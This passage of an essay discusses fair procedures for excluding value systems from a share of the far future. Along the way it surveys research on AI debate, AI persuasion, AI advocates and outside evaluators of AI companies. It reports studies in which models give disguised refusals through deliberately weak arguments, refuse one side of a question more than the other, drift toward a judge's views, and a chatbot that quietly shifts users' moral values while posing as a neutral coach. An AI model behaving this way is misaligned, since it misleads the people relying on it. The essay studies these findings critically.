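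Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. That July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the main requirements for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. The amended timetable, reprinted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones only three sections of Chapter III, so it does not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. But those three sections include the rules that define a high-risk system and require developers to give their customers information about it. A company could therefore argue that it cannot yet say much, or even that no system is officially high-risk before December 2027.

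### From loans to value systems

The three grounds for reversal are useful for exclusions too. An excluding body might rely on a bad translation of the community's scripture, or attribute one sect's practices to everyone. The body should therefore show the community its description of the creed before judging the creed, just as a bank could show an applicant her file.

The body might also have to choose between equally well-supported readings. Suppose that 100 qualified scholars study the creed, and 70 conclude that it meets the criterion for exclusion while 30 conclude that it does not. If the body has no reason to trust any of them more than the others, it should put the probability that the creed meets the criterion at roughly 70%, well below a threshold of 90%. A bank can check its models against what past borrowers did, but nobody has a record of what a creed's followers do when they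 control galaxies. The body therefore cannot check that its scholars are equally reliable, and it might choose the ones who agree with it.

Neglected evidence could include how the community treats people who leave. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with the best possible models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, but their proof works only when the threshold is one half. Suppose that a body excludes a creed only if the probability that it meets the criterion for exclusion is at least 90%. It assesses 100 creeds, each with a probability of 92%, so it excludes them all and makes 8 mistakes on average. New evidence then raises the probability to 95% for half of them and lowers it to 89% for the rest. The body now excludes the first 50, of which 2.5 on average don't meet the criterion, and admits the other 50, of which 44.5 do, making 47 mistakes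 in total.

The new evidence was still worth having. A threshold of 0.9 counts each wrongful exclusion as nine wrongful admissions, and on that weighting the harm falls from 8 × 9 = 72 to 2.5 × 9 + 44.5 = 67. So the body should consider all the evidence, but nobody should judge the body by its total number of mistakes.

A deeper problem is that Freiesleben and colleagues judge decision-makers by the decision-makers' own norms. This works for loans because the bank and the applicant both think that people who would repay should get the money, so they disagree only about whether this applicant would. But the religious community and the utilitarians also disagree about what counts as intolerable. If the utilitarians' norm condemned all preventable illness, and they correctly predicted that the community would allow some, excluding the community would be correct in both formal senses. The community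 would then have no grounds to challenge the decision, even though its whole complaint is that the norm is wrong.

The parties can avoid part of this problem by holding the excluding body to the criterion they all signed, whatever its members privately believe. Some disputes about values then become disputes about whether the body applied an agreed rule correctly. But this does not help a community that never signed, and parties can sign without noticing that they understand a word like "suffering" differently. The community should therefore be able to contest the body's interpretation of the criterion as well as its facts. Otherwise it could end up like the plaintiffs in Stewart's platform cases, who had all the evidence they needed but no claim the law would recognise.

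## AI systems as advocates for a challenged value system

If no human is willing and able to defend a value system, the body deciding whether to exclude it could appoint an AI system to argue for it. The most likely candidate is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It could read all of the tradition's writings and respond to every point in the charge, and it could not be intimidated by threats to family, as a human advocate could. But a fluent defence may mislead the judges or differ from the one the value system's holders would have made, and the deciding body may have trained the AI system itself.

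### How AI debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question over several rounds, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A judge who cannot check a long argument may still be able to check the one step that the opposing debater says is false.

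Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks it questions. A body deciding whether to exclude a value system would be in much the same position as this judge if it heard only the accusers.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount the mixed results of early debate experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped them further. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that without a hidden text, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one. Debate therefore seems to help most when the debaters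 know something the judge doesn't, which is promising for an obscure creed whose judges have never read its books.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Few people would judge a value system with an open mind. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants assessed factual statements, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical masks. They answered before and after hearing either a debate or a single adviser.

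Carro and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 on little-known developments in science and technology, choosing judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. They also used AI judges.

| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People judging COVID-19 claims (Rahman) | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| People judging science and technology (Carro) | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
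| Claude Sonnet 4 judging science and technology, with no belief assigned (Carro) | 85% → 79% | 84% → 77% |

Human judges benefited from hearing both sides, but not from hearing only one. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, only 49% of the judges who started with the right answer and then heard an adviser argue for the wrong one still had it right at the end. A body deciding whether to exclude a value system runs the same risk if it hears only from a mistaken accuser.

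The second experiment's result is slightly weaker than it looks, because the people who heard debates started below the 50% expected from guessing and so had more room to improve than those who heard an adviser. Neither experiment shows that debate makes judges reliable. Carro and colleagues found that among people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, 75% were right. If the parties require a probability above 0.9 before they exclude anyone, they can't rely on a confident judge's word that the evidence meets that threshold.

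Pooling people's separate votes and giving confident voters more weight helped more, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the case after the debate added almost nothing, so a body deciding on exclusion should collect its judges' votes before they talk to each other.

AI judges are a worse choice for now. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but most of the other models gained little or got worse. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after it read the debates. Panels made of copies of one model also tended to follow the majority, whether or not it was right. In seven-judge panels, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. Panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds reversed this pattern, with minority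 judges giving up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The method matters, though, because Rahman and colleagues got better results from AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people, which reached 78.5% accuracy.

### Moral questions have no answer key

Researchers could score these judges because every question had a known answer, but nobody has a list of known answers to moral disputes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas, such as whether to break the law or break a promise. A weaker model judged the debates. Before the debates, the researchers asked each debater for its own answer several times in different words, and kept only the questions that each model answered consistently.

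AI debaters won more often when they defended the answer they normally gave. But another model, comparing individual arguments without knowing which answer that was, rated the arguments against it as clearer and more relevant. Debaters also tended to switch to the judge's side when they could choose a side and had read a description of a judge who disagreed with them. An AI advocate therefore needs to be assigned a fixed position, because it may otherwise tell the judges what they already think.

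In the debates where both sides argued at once, the judge gave its most common answer to each question about 84.5% of the time, whichever models were debating. Those answers may have been better, or the judge may have in effect made up its mind before the debate. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior views played a large part. The experiment had no answer key, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

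The original case for debate is also weaker here, because people can disagree about morality without anyone lying. If the utilitarians and the religious community agree on the facts and differ only about what is intolerable, neither debater can expose a false step in the other's argument.

Debate can still help with the factual parts of a charge, such as what a creed's texts say, how its followers behave and whether they can leave. It might also help with forecasts. An excluding body could test its procedure on obscure historical movements by asking judges to predict from the early evidence whether a movement persecuted anyone once it gained power. Those predictions can be checked against what happened, though a movement that ran a small town is only a rough guide to one that would run a galaxy.

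### Does a skilled advocate improve judgment or merely win?

Language models are better than expert humans at changing people's minds in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had picked the policy issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI systems still shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

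The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they produced more text, averaging 294 words a message compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought it had made things up. The AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but an exclusion could have become permanent by then.

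Other experiments give little reason to think that true claims will prevail on their own. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of 76,977 people in Britain, found that the most persuasive models and prompts tended to be the least accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), models could raise Americans' belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, although later corrections reversed the increase. Chatbots may also be able to change moral views. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot instructed to act as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" while quietly pushing people's ratings of an immoral act up or down.

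Judges learn to distrust a bad adviser only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people advice from a model that was always right or always wrong. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation trusted the good adviser 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without that feedback, the bad adviser persuaded people 48% of the time and the good one 38%. A body that excludes value systems would have no such feedback, because nobody would tell it when an exclusion had been a mistake.

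Most of this research used a single persuader with no opponent. Khan's more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but each faced an opponent that could expose its errors. Persuasive skill is therefore most dangerous when only one side has it. The accusers and the defence should have equally capable systems and the same word limit, and a person should check every factual claim before the judges rely on it.

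An advocate can win often without improving the excluding body's judgment. In the earlier illustration, the body flagged 4.5 value systems rightly and 9.5 wrongly, and an opponent who cleared only wrongly flagged systems cut the wrongful exclusions to 1.9. An advocate that won four cases out of five, whatever their merits, would cut them just as far, but it would also clear 3.6 of the 4.5 rightly flagged systems. Only 0.9 of the remaining 2.8 exclusions would be correct, about a third, which is the same proportion as without an advocate. The body could have had fewer exclusions without any advocate by applying its own standard of proof. To show that it improves judgment, an advocate has to win more often for acceptable systems than for unacceptable ones, and the body should test this on cases with known answers before appointing it.

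### The Habermas Machine

An AI system could also mediate between the parties instead of taking a side. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group write their opinions on a question. One model drafts group statements, and another predicts how strongly the members would endorse each one. The members criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it.

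The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators a little over 56% of the time, and groups ended up less divided. The team later replicated the findings with a representative British sample.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the AI mediator's first statements gave minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave them more than that. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports that support tended to grow more for majority positions. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns what the statements said and the second concerns how people's opinions changed. A minority view could get extra weight in a statement and still lose supporters.

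*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) collects criticisms of the project. Volpe argues that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, so a system that searches for agreement may work against the free exchange he had in mind. Palomo Hernández points out that deciding what the system should maximise is already a moral choice.

This second criticism is serious when the decision is about exclusion. Nearly everyone could endorse a statement that excludes the religious community while respectfully acknowledging its objections. The machine might be very good at finding terms that everybody can live with, such as a guaranteed right to leave, but someone still has to argue the community's case if the talks fail. *Habermolt* (2026) comes closer to that by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, though these representatives have living people to consult,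 and an advocate for a value system with no living adherents would not.

### Would adherents recognise the defence?

An AI system can argue successfully for a value system and still misdescribe it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared the answers models gave when speaking as members of a group with answers from actual members and from outsiders imitating them. For several groups, including people with impaired vision, the models' answers were often more like the outsiders'. This is probably because text that names a group is often written by outsiders. The problem would be worse for a persecuted creed, since its enemies may have written most of the surviving text about it.

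Models can also reproduce a group's opinions but not its reactions. In an experiment in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), adults became less confident in a religious belief when an expert they trusted called its mechanism "a mystery". Models playing those adults matched their starting confidence but showed no drop. An AI advocate could make the same kind of mistake in a negotiation by refusing a compromise its clients would welcome or accepting one they would hate.

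Models also treat belief systems differently. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, told 20 models that a user was thinking of switching between two religious or non-religious identities, and tested every ordered pair of 14 identities. On average, the models were warmer about joining Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism than about leaving them, and cooler towards atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. Some differences may be reasonable, since not every religion seeks converts. Still, a Jehovah's Witness might want to know about this before accepting one of these models as an advocate.

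*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an advocate. It gave five models 555 personal dilemmas from eight traditions, one of them secular, and scored the advice from −1 to +1 against each tradition's own texts. After each answer, the user pushed back. In one case, a Catholic asked about assisted dying for a father with cancer. GPT-5.6 Terra scored +1 for explaining the Church's objection and recommending palliative care. The user then asked it to set faith aside, and it scored −1 for replying that the father's choice carried great weight under secular ethics.

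Telling a model the user's religion was usually enough to make its first answer faithful, but not to keep its answers steady. A one-page guide from the tradition improved both. An AI advocate should therefore work from the same kind of written statement of the creed as a human advocate. One weakness is that AI models assigned the scores. Reviewers who knew the tradition had also audited the test material for only three of the eight traditions.

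### Refusals, weak arguments and the advocate's maker

The simplest way for an AI advocate to fail is to refuse to argue the case. *Clash of Languages* (2026) counted 790 refusals from 11 models on 14 political topics, about 1% of the responses. But the models refused to argue against a proposal 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for one, so a low overall refusal rate can still put one side at a disadvantage.

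A model can also agree to defend a value system and then argue for it badly. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) asked 15 models for persuasive paragraphs defending false claims. Some paragraphs did not support the claim at all, which amounts to a disguised refusal. Once the researchers excluded those, the models that declined most often appeared most persuasive. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 91%, against a median of 63%. A weak defence may therefore be poor evidence about the value system, or even about the model's ability.

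A model's writing habits could also weaken its defence of a value system if they lead it to offer a compromise before answering the charge. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and models on New York Times debate questions. After a paragraph of rebuttal, models moved straight to a proposal 36% of the time, compared with 18% for people.

Whoever builds an AI advocate influences how it argues. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models identical political requests set in China, a foreign country or an invented one. Models from Chinese developers refused far more often when the setting was China. They were also reluctant to help with peaceful rallies *in favour of* the government, which is consistent with a concern about people organising rather than about criticism. The study does not establish that Chinese regulation caused this.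 But an excluding body that trained its own advocate should worry that the model might argue freely about other bodies' exclusions but not about that body's own.

Anthropic says in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that it wants its model to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. It tested two models with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, and they scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness. One of those models did the grading, although OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with its judgments of even-handedness 92% of the time. The test focused on American politics and did not require Democrats or Republicans to confirm that they recognised their own views in the responses.

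Anthropic wants its model to give the best case for "most viewpoints", but a value system facing exclusion is likely to be among the exceptions. It has also trained models not to produce rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views. This is sensible for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, but it may hinder an advocate, whose job is to change the judges' minds.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone has access to the best systems, the companies that build them could bias a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue. The accused side should therefore be able to choose its model from several developers, none with a stake in the result. Before the hearing, the same model should write both the accusation and the defence, so that everyone can check whether it argues both equally fully. The record should include every request the model refuses.

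### A worked example: the charge against Stoicism

Stoicism, a philosophy of ancient Greece and Rome, is a useful test case. The original school died out long ago, and its Greek founders' works survive mostly in quotations by other writers, some of them hostile, but people who call themselves Stoics today can still check what an advocate says. Suppose the parties have agreed to exclude any view that would lead people to deliberately cause suffering on a large scale, and someone files a one-page charge against Stoicism with three claims.

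| The charge | The AI advocate's reply | The accuser's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stoics deny that pain is bad. | True in their technical sense, since they called only vice bad. But they classed health and freedom from pain as "preferred", meaning worth choosing when virtue is not at stake. | People who rank pain so low will do little to prevent it. |
| Stoics do not care about others. Epictetus tells parents to remember, as they kiss a child, that the child is mortal. | Epictetus was preparing parents for grief. Seneca wrote in *On Mercy* that a wise person helps the shipwrecked and the poor. | The same work treats pity as a fault. |
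| With a galaxy, Stoics would create people in misery to train their characters. | Enduring hardship is different from inflicting it, and the charge cites no Stoic who proposed inflicting it. | In *On Providence*, Seneca praises a god who hardens good people through adversity. Stoics might imitate that god. |

Modern Stoics would check whether they could endorse the reply. They might object that "preferred" makes health sound like a matter of taste. Many have also given up the ancient belief in providence, so they may not want anyone to defend *On Providence* for them. The advocate would then have to specify which Stoicism it represents. For a stricter test, 20 Stoics could each read the AI system's statement beside one by a practising Stoic and try to identify which was which. If they chose at random, 15 or more would be right about 2% of the time, so a score that high would suggest that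 something in the AI statement sounds foreign to them. Scholars could do the same for the ancient school, though they could check only accuracy and could not consent on anyone's behalf.

The accusers would check the quotations and look for what the advocate left out. *On Providence* is the obvious omission, and an honest advocate would have raised it first. The accusers would also point out that Seneca urged masters to treat slaves kindly but did not call for an end to slavery. That's a fair criticism of Seneca, but they would have to explain how it shows a plan to create suffering.

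The judges would compare each claim with the agreed criterion, which concerns what a view's holders would do. The first claim is about the Stoics' theory of pain and the second is about their alleged coldness, so neither would be a ground for exclusion even if the judges accepted it entirely. Only the forecast in the third claim would be relevant. Each judge should write down a probability for it before talking to the others. The judges should read the two sides' claims both as plain lists and in full prose, in case the better writer had an advantage.

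The charge should fail on this evidence. The passages show that Stoics admired endurance and that Seneca thought hardship came from a god, but they contain no proposal to make people miserable on purpose. If the accusers later found a present-day Stoic group with such a plan, they would have a case against that group.

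## Applying these procedures to values in the long-term future

The charge against Stoicism was fairly easy to judge because the parties had already agreed on a criterion and on who would apply it. People who write about dividing the long-term future have said a lot about why groups should trade with each other, but very little about how they would reach this kind of agreement.

### Who would judge?

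Forethought's essay on moral trade describes the conditions a judge would face, though it doesn't say who the judge would be. If only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral view. The terms of any bargain also depend on each party's strength and on what happens if the talks fail. A strong party could therefore insist on a criterion for exclusion that its rivals happen to meet.

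In an essay in the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill (2025) argues that people should act as if they have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to one vision today would be a great mistake. He wants society to reach a state in which many moral views can flourish and many futures remain open. Permanently excluding a value system is hard to reconcile with that aim because it closes off some futures.

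Few writers have proposed who should decide which values to exclude. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) comes closest. It describes an AI system that learns a community's values only if they pass a universal moral threshold. Meritocracy and egalitarianism pass, while the claim that undocumented immigrants have no right to basic protections fails. The paper leaves open whether experts, ordinary people or both should supply the moral judgments, although the answer could decide most of the hard cases.

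Goldstein and Salib (*Liberalism Forever*, 2026) doubt that the far future needs radically new institutions. They would adapt markets and democracy, in which losers accept a decision because they expect a chance to reverse it. They also question why anyone would want AI-backed deals that last much longer than ordinary contracts and laws. This is a good argument against permanent exclusions.

They argue that trade can correct an unequal starting distribution, but this is less help to an excluded group, which may have nothing to trade. The religious community could bargain for what it wants most if it had even one galaxy, but with nothing it would depend on charity. And as Forethought points out, some views are so easy to satisfy that giving them a small share would take very little from everyone else.

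### Threats are a separate problem

Forethought illustrates threats with Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If she carries out the threat, the damage depends on how heavily bad outcomes count against good ones. MacAskill personally estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times the weight of good things. Suppose 5% of all resources go to carrying out threats, and each unit of the other 95% does as much good as a unit spent on threats does harm, before weighting. If harm has ten times the weight of good, the total value falls from 100 to 95 − 50 = 45.

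Alice is indifferent to animals, as many people are. The problem is that she uses this indifference to make threats. A rule against threats would apply to everyone, and anyone who broke it would lose the resources they had used to make the threat. Enforcing the rule would not require anyone to decide whether indifference to animals is intolerable.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar line in an essay on how to treat agents with different values. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to make paperclips. He would consider it a catastrophic waste if they honestly acquired most of the galaxies, but he still thinks competing with them is very different from fighting off an attacker. He would not, however, let people torture anyone, even in their own backyards. By this reasoning, anyone who brings the charge against the religious community has to identify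 victims.

It can be hard to tell a threat from an honest offer. Suppose the community offers to cure its sick in return for another galaxy. This is moral trade if it would have left them untreated anyway, but extortion if it created more sick people so that it could demand more in return. An investigator would have to find out what the community would have done if nobody had been willing to give it anything.

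Forethought doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevents threats, or that such a system would be stable. But the parties who want one can refuse to trade with anyone who won't agree to it, without examining anyone's values.

### An invented procedure and an invented case

The procedure below combines features of the institutions and research covered so far, but nobody has tried it. The accused is the religious community.

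1. Before anyone makes an accusation, the parties agree to exclude only a value system whose holders would inflict severe suffering, on a large scale, on beings who cannot escape it. They list the beings this covers and test the wording on their own creeds first. They also agree that wrongful exclusion is nine times as bad as wrongful admission, which sets the threshold at 0.9.
2. The utilitarians file a charge. They cite a scripture that praises suffering, a plan to withhold cures, and testimony that a strict branch of the community punishes people who leave. A screening judge strikes out their complaint that the galaxies would contain too little wellbeing, because the criterion doesn't mention it.
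3. The community receives all the evidence and corrects the description of its creed. The scripture turns out to be about martyrs who chose to suffer.
4. The community picks its own advocate, and so does the strict branch, because the two disagree about leaving. A fund that the accusers cannot cut pays both.
5. Each party strikes names from a list of possible judges, and a lottery picks nine of the rest. Nobody who would gain from an exclusion may serve. Each judge writes down a probability before talking to the others.
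6. The panel publishes its reasons, including any dissents, and chooses the mildest measure that would deal with the danger.
7. A new panel reviews the measure at a fixed date, and the measure lapses unless that panel renews it.

The hardest argument is about the word "inflict". The community says it only declines to prevent illness. The utilitarians reply that creating a child who will catch a curable disease, and then withholding the cure, is inflicting the disease. The panel rules that withholding a cure counts as inflicting the disease if the person can't get the cure by leaving the community. The case then depends on whether people really can leave, which is easier to investigate than the worth of hardship.

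The panel has four options. The probabilities and dates are illustrative.

| Decision | When the panel may choose it | What happens to the share | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | The charge fails | The group gets all of it | Only on a new charge |
| Conditions | Probability above one third, and conditions would remove most of the danger | The group gets it, with inspectors | Every 25 years |
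| Reserve | Probability above one half, and no condition would be enough | The group gets enough to live on, and the rest stays unspent | After 50 years |
| Exclusion | Probability above 0.9, and nothing milder would be enough | Others may use nine tenths, and one tenth stays unspent in case of readmission | Every 100 years |

For the main community, the judges' median probability is 0.6 if nobody guarantees a right to leave. It falls to 0.1 if the community accepts inspectors and pays for transport to other settlements, including for children once they are old enough to decide. The community agrees, so the panel admits it on those conditions. The strict branch refuses these terms. Its median is 0.8, which is too low for exclusion, so the panel puts the branch's part of the share in reserve.

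If a later panel excludes the branch, the accusers should not get half of what it loses. That share could instead go to things that every party values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* illustrates the general problem by imagining a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can use it for simulations of themselves or for something everyone values, and all would be better off if they all chose the second. The utilitarians would still benefit a little from the forfeited share, which is one more reason to keep them off the panel.

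### What a reserve is worth

Without a reserve, the panel would have to admit a branch it thinks is probably dangerous, because 0.8 is below the agreed threshold. To see what the reserve adds, suppose wrongly excluding the branch does a harm of 90, wrongly admitting it does a harm of 10, and waiting 50 years does a harm of 1 if the branch turns out to be acceptable and none if it doesn't.

Excluding the branch now has an expected harm of 0.2 × 90 = 18. Admitting it has an expected harm of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the panel waits, and the review then judges either kind of group correctly 95% of the time, the expected harm is

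0.2 × 1 + 0.05 × (18 + 8) = 1.5.

The benefit of waiting comes entirely from what people learn in the meantime. If they learn nothing, the later panel will admit the branch anyway, and the expected harm is 8.2, slightly more than if it were admitted at once. With these figures, waiting is better only if the review would be right more than 70% of the time.

The parties could learn more by letting the branch settle one planet under inspection. But a group that wants a galaxy has a strong incentive to behave well on one planet for 50 years, so 95% is probably too optimistic. Although 50 years is a short time for a galaxy, it is most of a person's life, so the branch should get enough for its living members to practise their faith in the meantime.

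A reserve also weakens the motive for false accusations, since nobody gets the disputed share while the case is open.

### If one party controls the most powerful AI

A party that controls the most advanced AI could ignore the panel and take the reserve. No procedure can prevent this by itself. If AI makes contracts impossible to break, the parties could write the panel's powers into a contract before anyone becomes dominant. But this would not protect them if one party controlled the AI that enforces the contract.

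Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful. They point out that arguments for lock-in often assume a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which no institution in history has had. They expect elections, separate branches of government and individual rights to prevent such an institution from emerging. But history is only weak evidence against future dominance of this kind, because nobody in the past could have used AI to replace soldiers and officials. The best reply is that the parties have to agree on the procedure and divide control over the reserve while each still needs something from the others.

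A dominant party might prefer to write the rules itself and then obey them. It could choose a criterion for exclusion that its rivals meet and a list of judges who share its outlook. Testing the criterion on the party's own values would expose some of this, and the lottery makes it harder to pick friendly judges. Neither safeguard works if the party also decides who may propose judges, so every group should be able to add names, including groups with few resources.

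Some people would rather not use a committee at all. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay addressed partly to AI developers, argues that no small group should directly decide how the future goes, but warns that design by committee would work badly in practice. The panel has a narrower job than designing a future, since it only decides whether someone has proved a charge.

### What AI developers let outsiders publish

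AI companies are the most likely to have this kind of control, and they have recently let some outside critics evaluate their models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

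Two days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require the team to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic approves the reports of newer evaluators. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

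METR has used its access to disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a related gap between the public and private versions of the same report, which only someone who had read both could have revealed. Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. The private version gave a best estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97.

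METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable worry. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and list important evidence it could not discuss.

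SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Aswad (2026) also asks, in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

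These companies now let reviewers they have chosen criticize them publicly, though the companies can withhold some of the evidence. That is real progress since June, but it falls far short of obeying a ruling, and the METR reviews concern risk and research speed rather than whose values should count. A panel that rules on excluding a value system would need METR's right to announce that someone had removed important evidence. It would also need the right, which METR lacks, to dismiss a charge if the accused cannot see the evidence that decides it.

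### Could a fair-looking procedure make things worse?

A procedure might make people accept an exclusion that a powerful party had already decided on. The sociologist Lauren Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for something similar in American employment law. Employers responded to anti-discrimination laws by writing policies and setting up complaint procedures. Judges gradually came to treat these as evidence of fairness, often without checking whether they worked. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become rituals in which auditors mostly check that an organisation has a system for checking itself.

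*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* applies a related criticism to Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The board may make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify how much power Meta has over public speech. Similarly, even an excellent hearing would not show that the parties had any right to divide up the galaxies.

Even if powerful parties would exclude people anyway, a procedure at least forces them to leave a record. But people who trust a sham procedure may stop resisting, so the procedure should be designed to make a sham easy to detect. For example, if three in ten charges were groundless, an accurate panel would uphold 20 in a row less than once in a thousand times. Nobody knows how many charges are groundless, so the parties should plant some groundless charges against groups that have agreed to take part.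 The panel should also be able to declare that it could not do its job, in which case nobody may exclude the accused.

### No procedure is neutral

The choice of procedure itself favours some values. A hearing that relies on written evidence and probabilities is much better suited to a creed with books and a tradition of argument than to people who believe they should not defend the sacred in front of unbelievers.

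Bias in these procedures can be hard to see. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a method in which a language model interviews people about difficult choices, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The method filters out ideological slogans to find the criteria that guide people's decisions. But for some believers, "God forbids it" is the whole reason, and the model could easily mistake it for a slogan.

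Carlsmith admits that liberal tolerance is not fully neutral. No procedure for excluding a value system is fully neutral either, and proving that one procedure is best would require another procedure to judge the proof. But having no procedure favours the values of whoever is strongest. The parties can at least remove the biases they notice. They could accept testimony about how people live as well as written arguments, and never treat silence as a confession. They should also be able to change the procedure later, an ability that Goldstein and Salib count among the strengths of democracy.

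Someone still has to write the first version, and a group may reject every version proposed. The others can hold that group to the rules against threats and cruelty, but they shouldn't treat its refusal to take part as evidence that it meets the criterion for exclusion.

### Views that seem too terrible to hear

Some people will say that certain views do not deserve a hearing. If a movement wants to enslave a whole people, a respectful debate about it insults those people and may win the movement new followers. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* describes an AI system that excludes inadmissible arguments before it deliberates, so that nobody has to take them seriously.

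The hearing does insult victims, and none of them should have to attend. But it is about whether the group would do what its accusers say, so it doesn't have to treat slavery as an open question. It can be short if the group has published its plans. If the accusers have the wrong group, only a hearing will reveal the mistake, and a filter that removes arguments beforehand would hide it.

Danger is a stronger reason for secrecy than offensiveness. Forethought notes that learning about threats can make people more likely to use them, so researchers are reluctant to publish on the subject. Others could learn how to commit extortion from a hearing about a group's plan for it. The panel could keep the technical details secret, as a court would with bomb-making instructions, and publish only the finding that a workable plan existed. The accused group already knows its own plan, so it can see the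 whole case against it even when the public can't.
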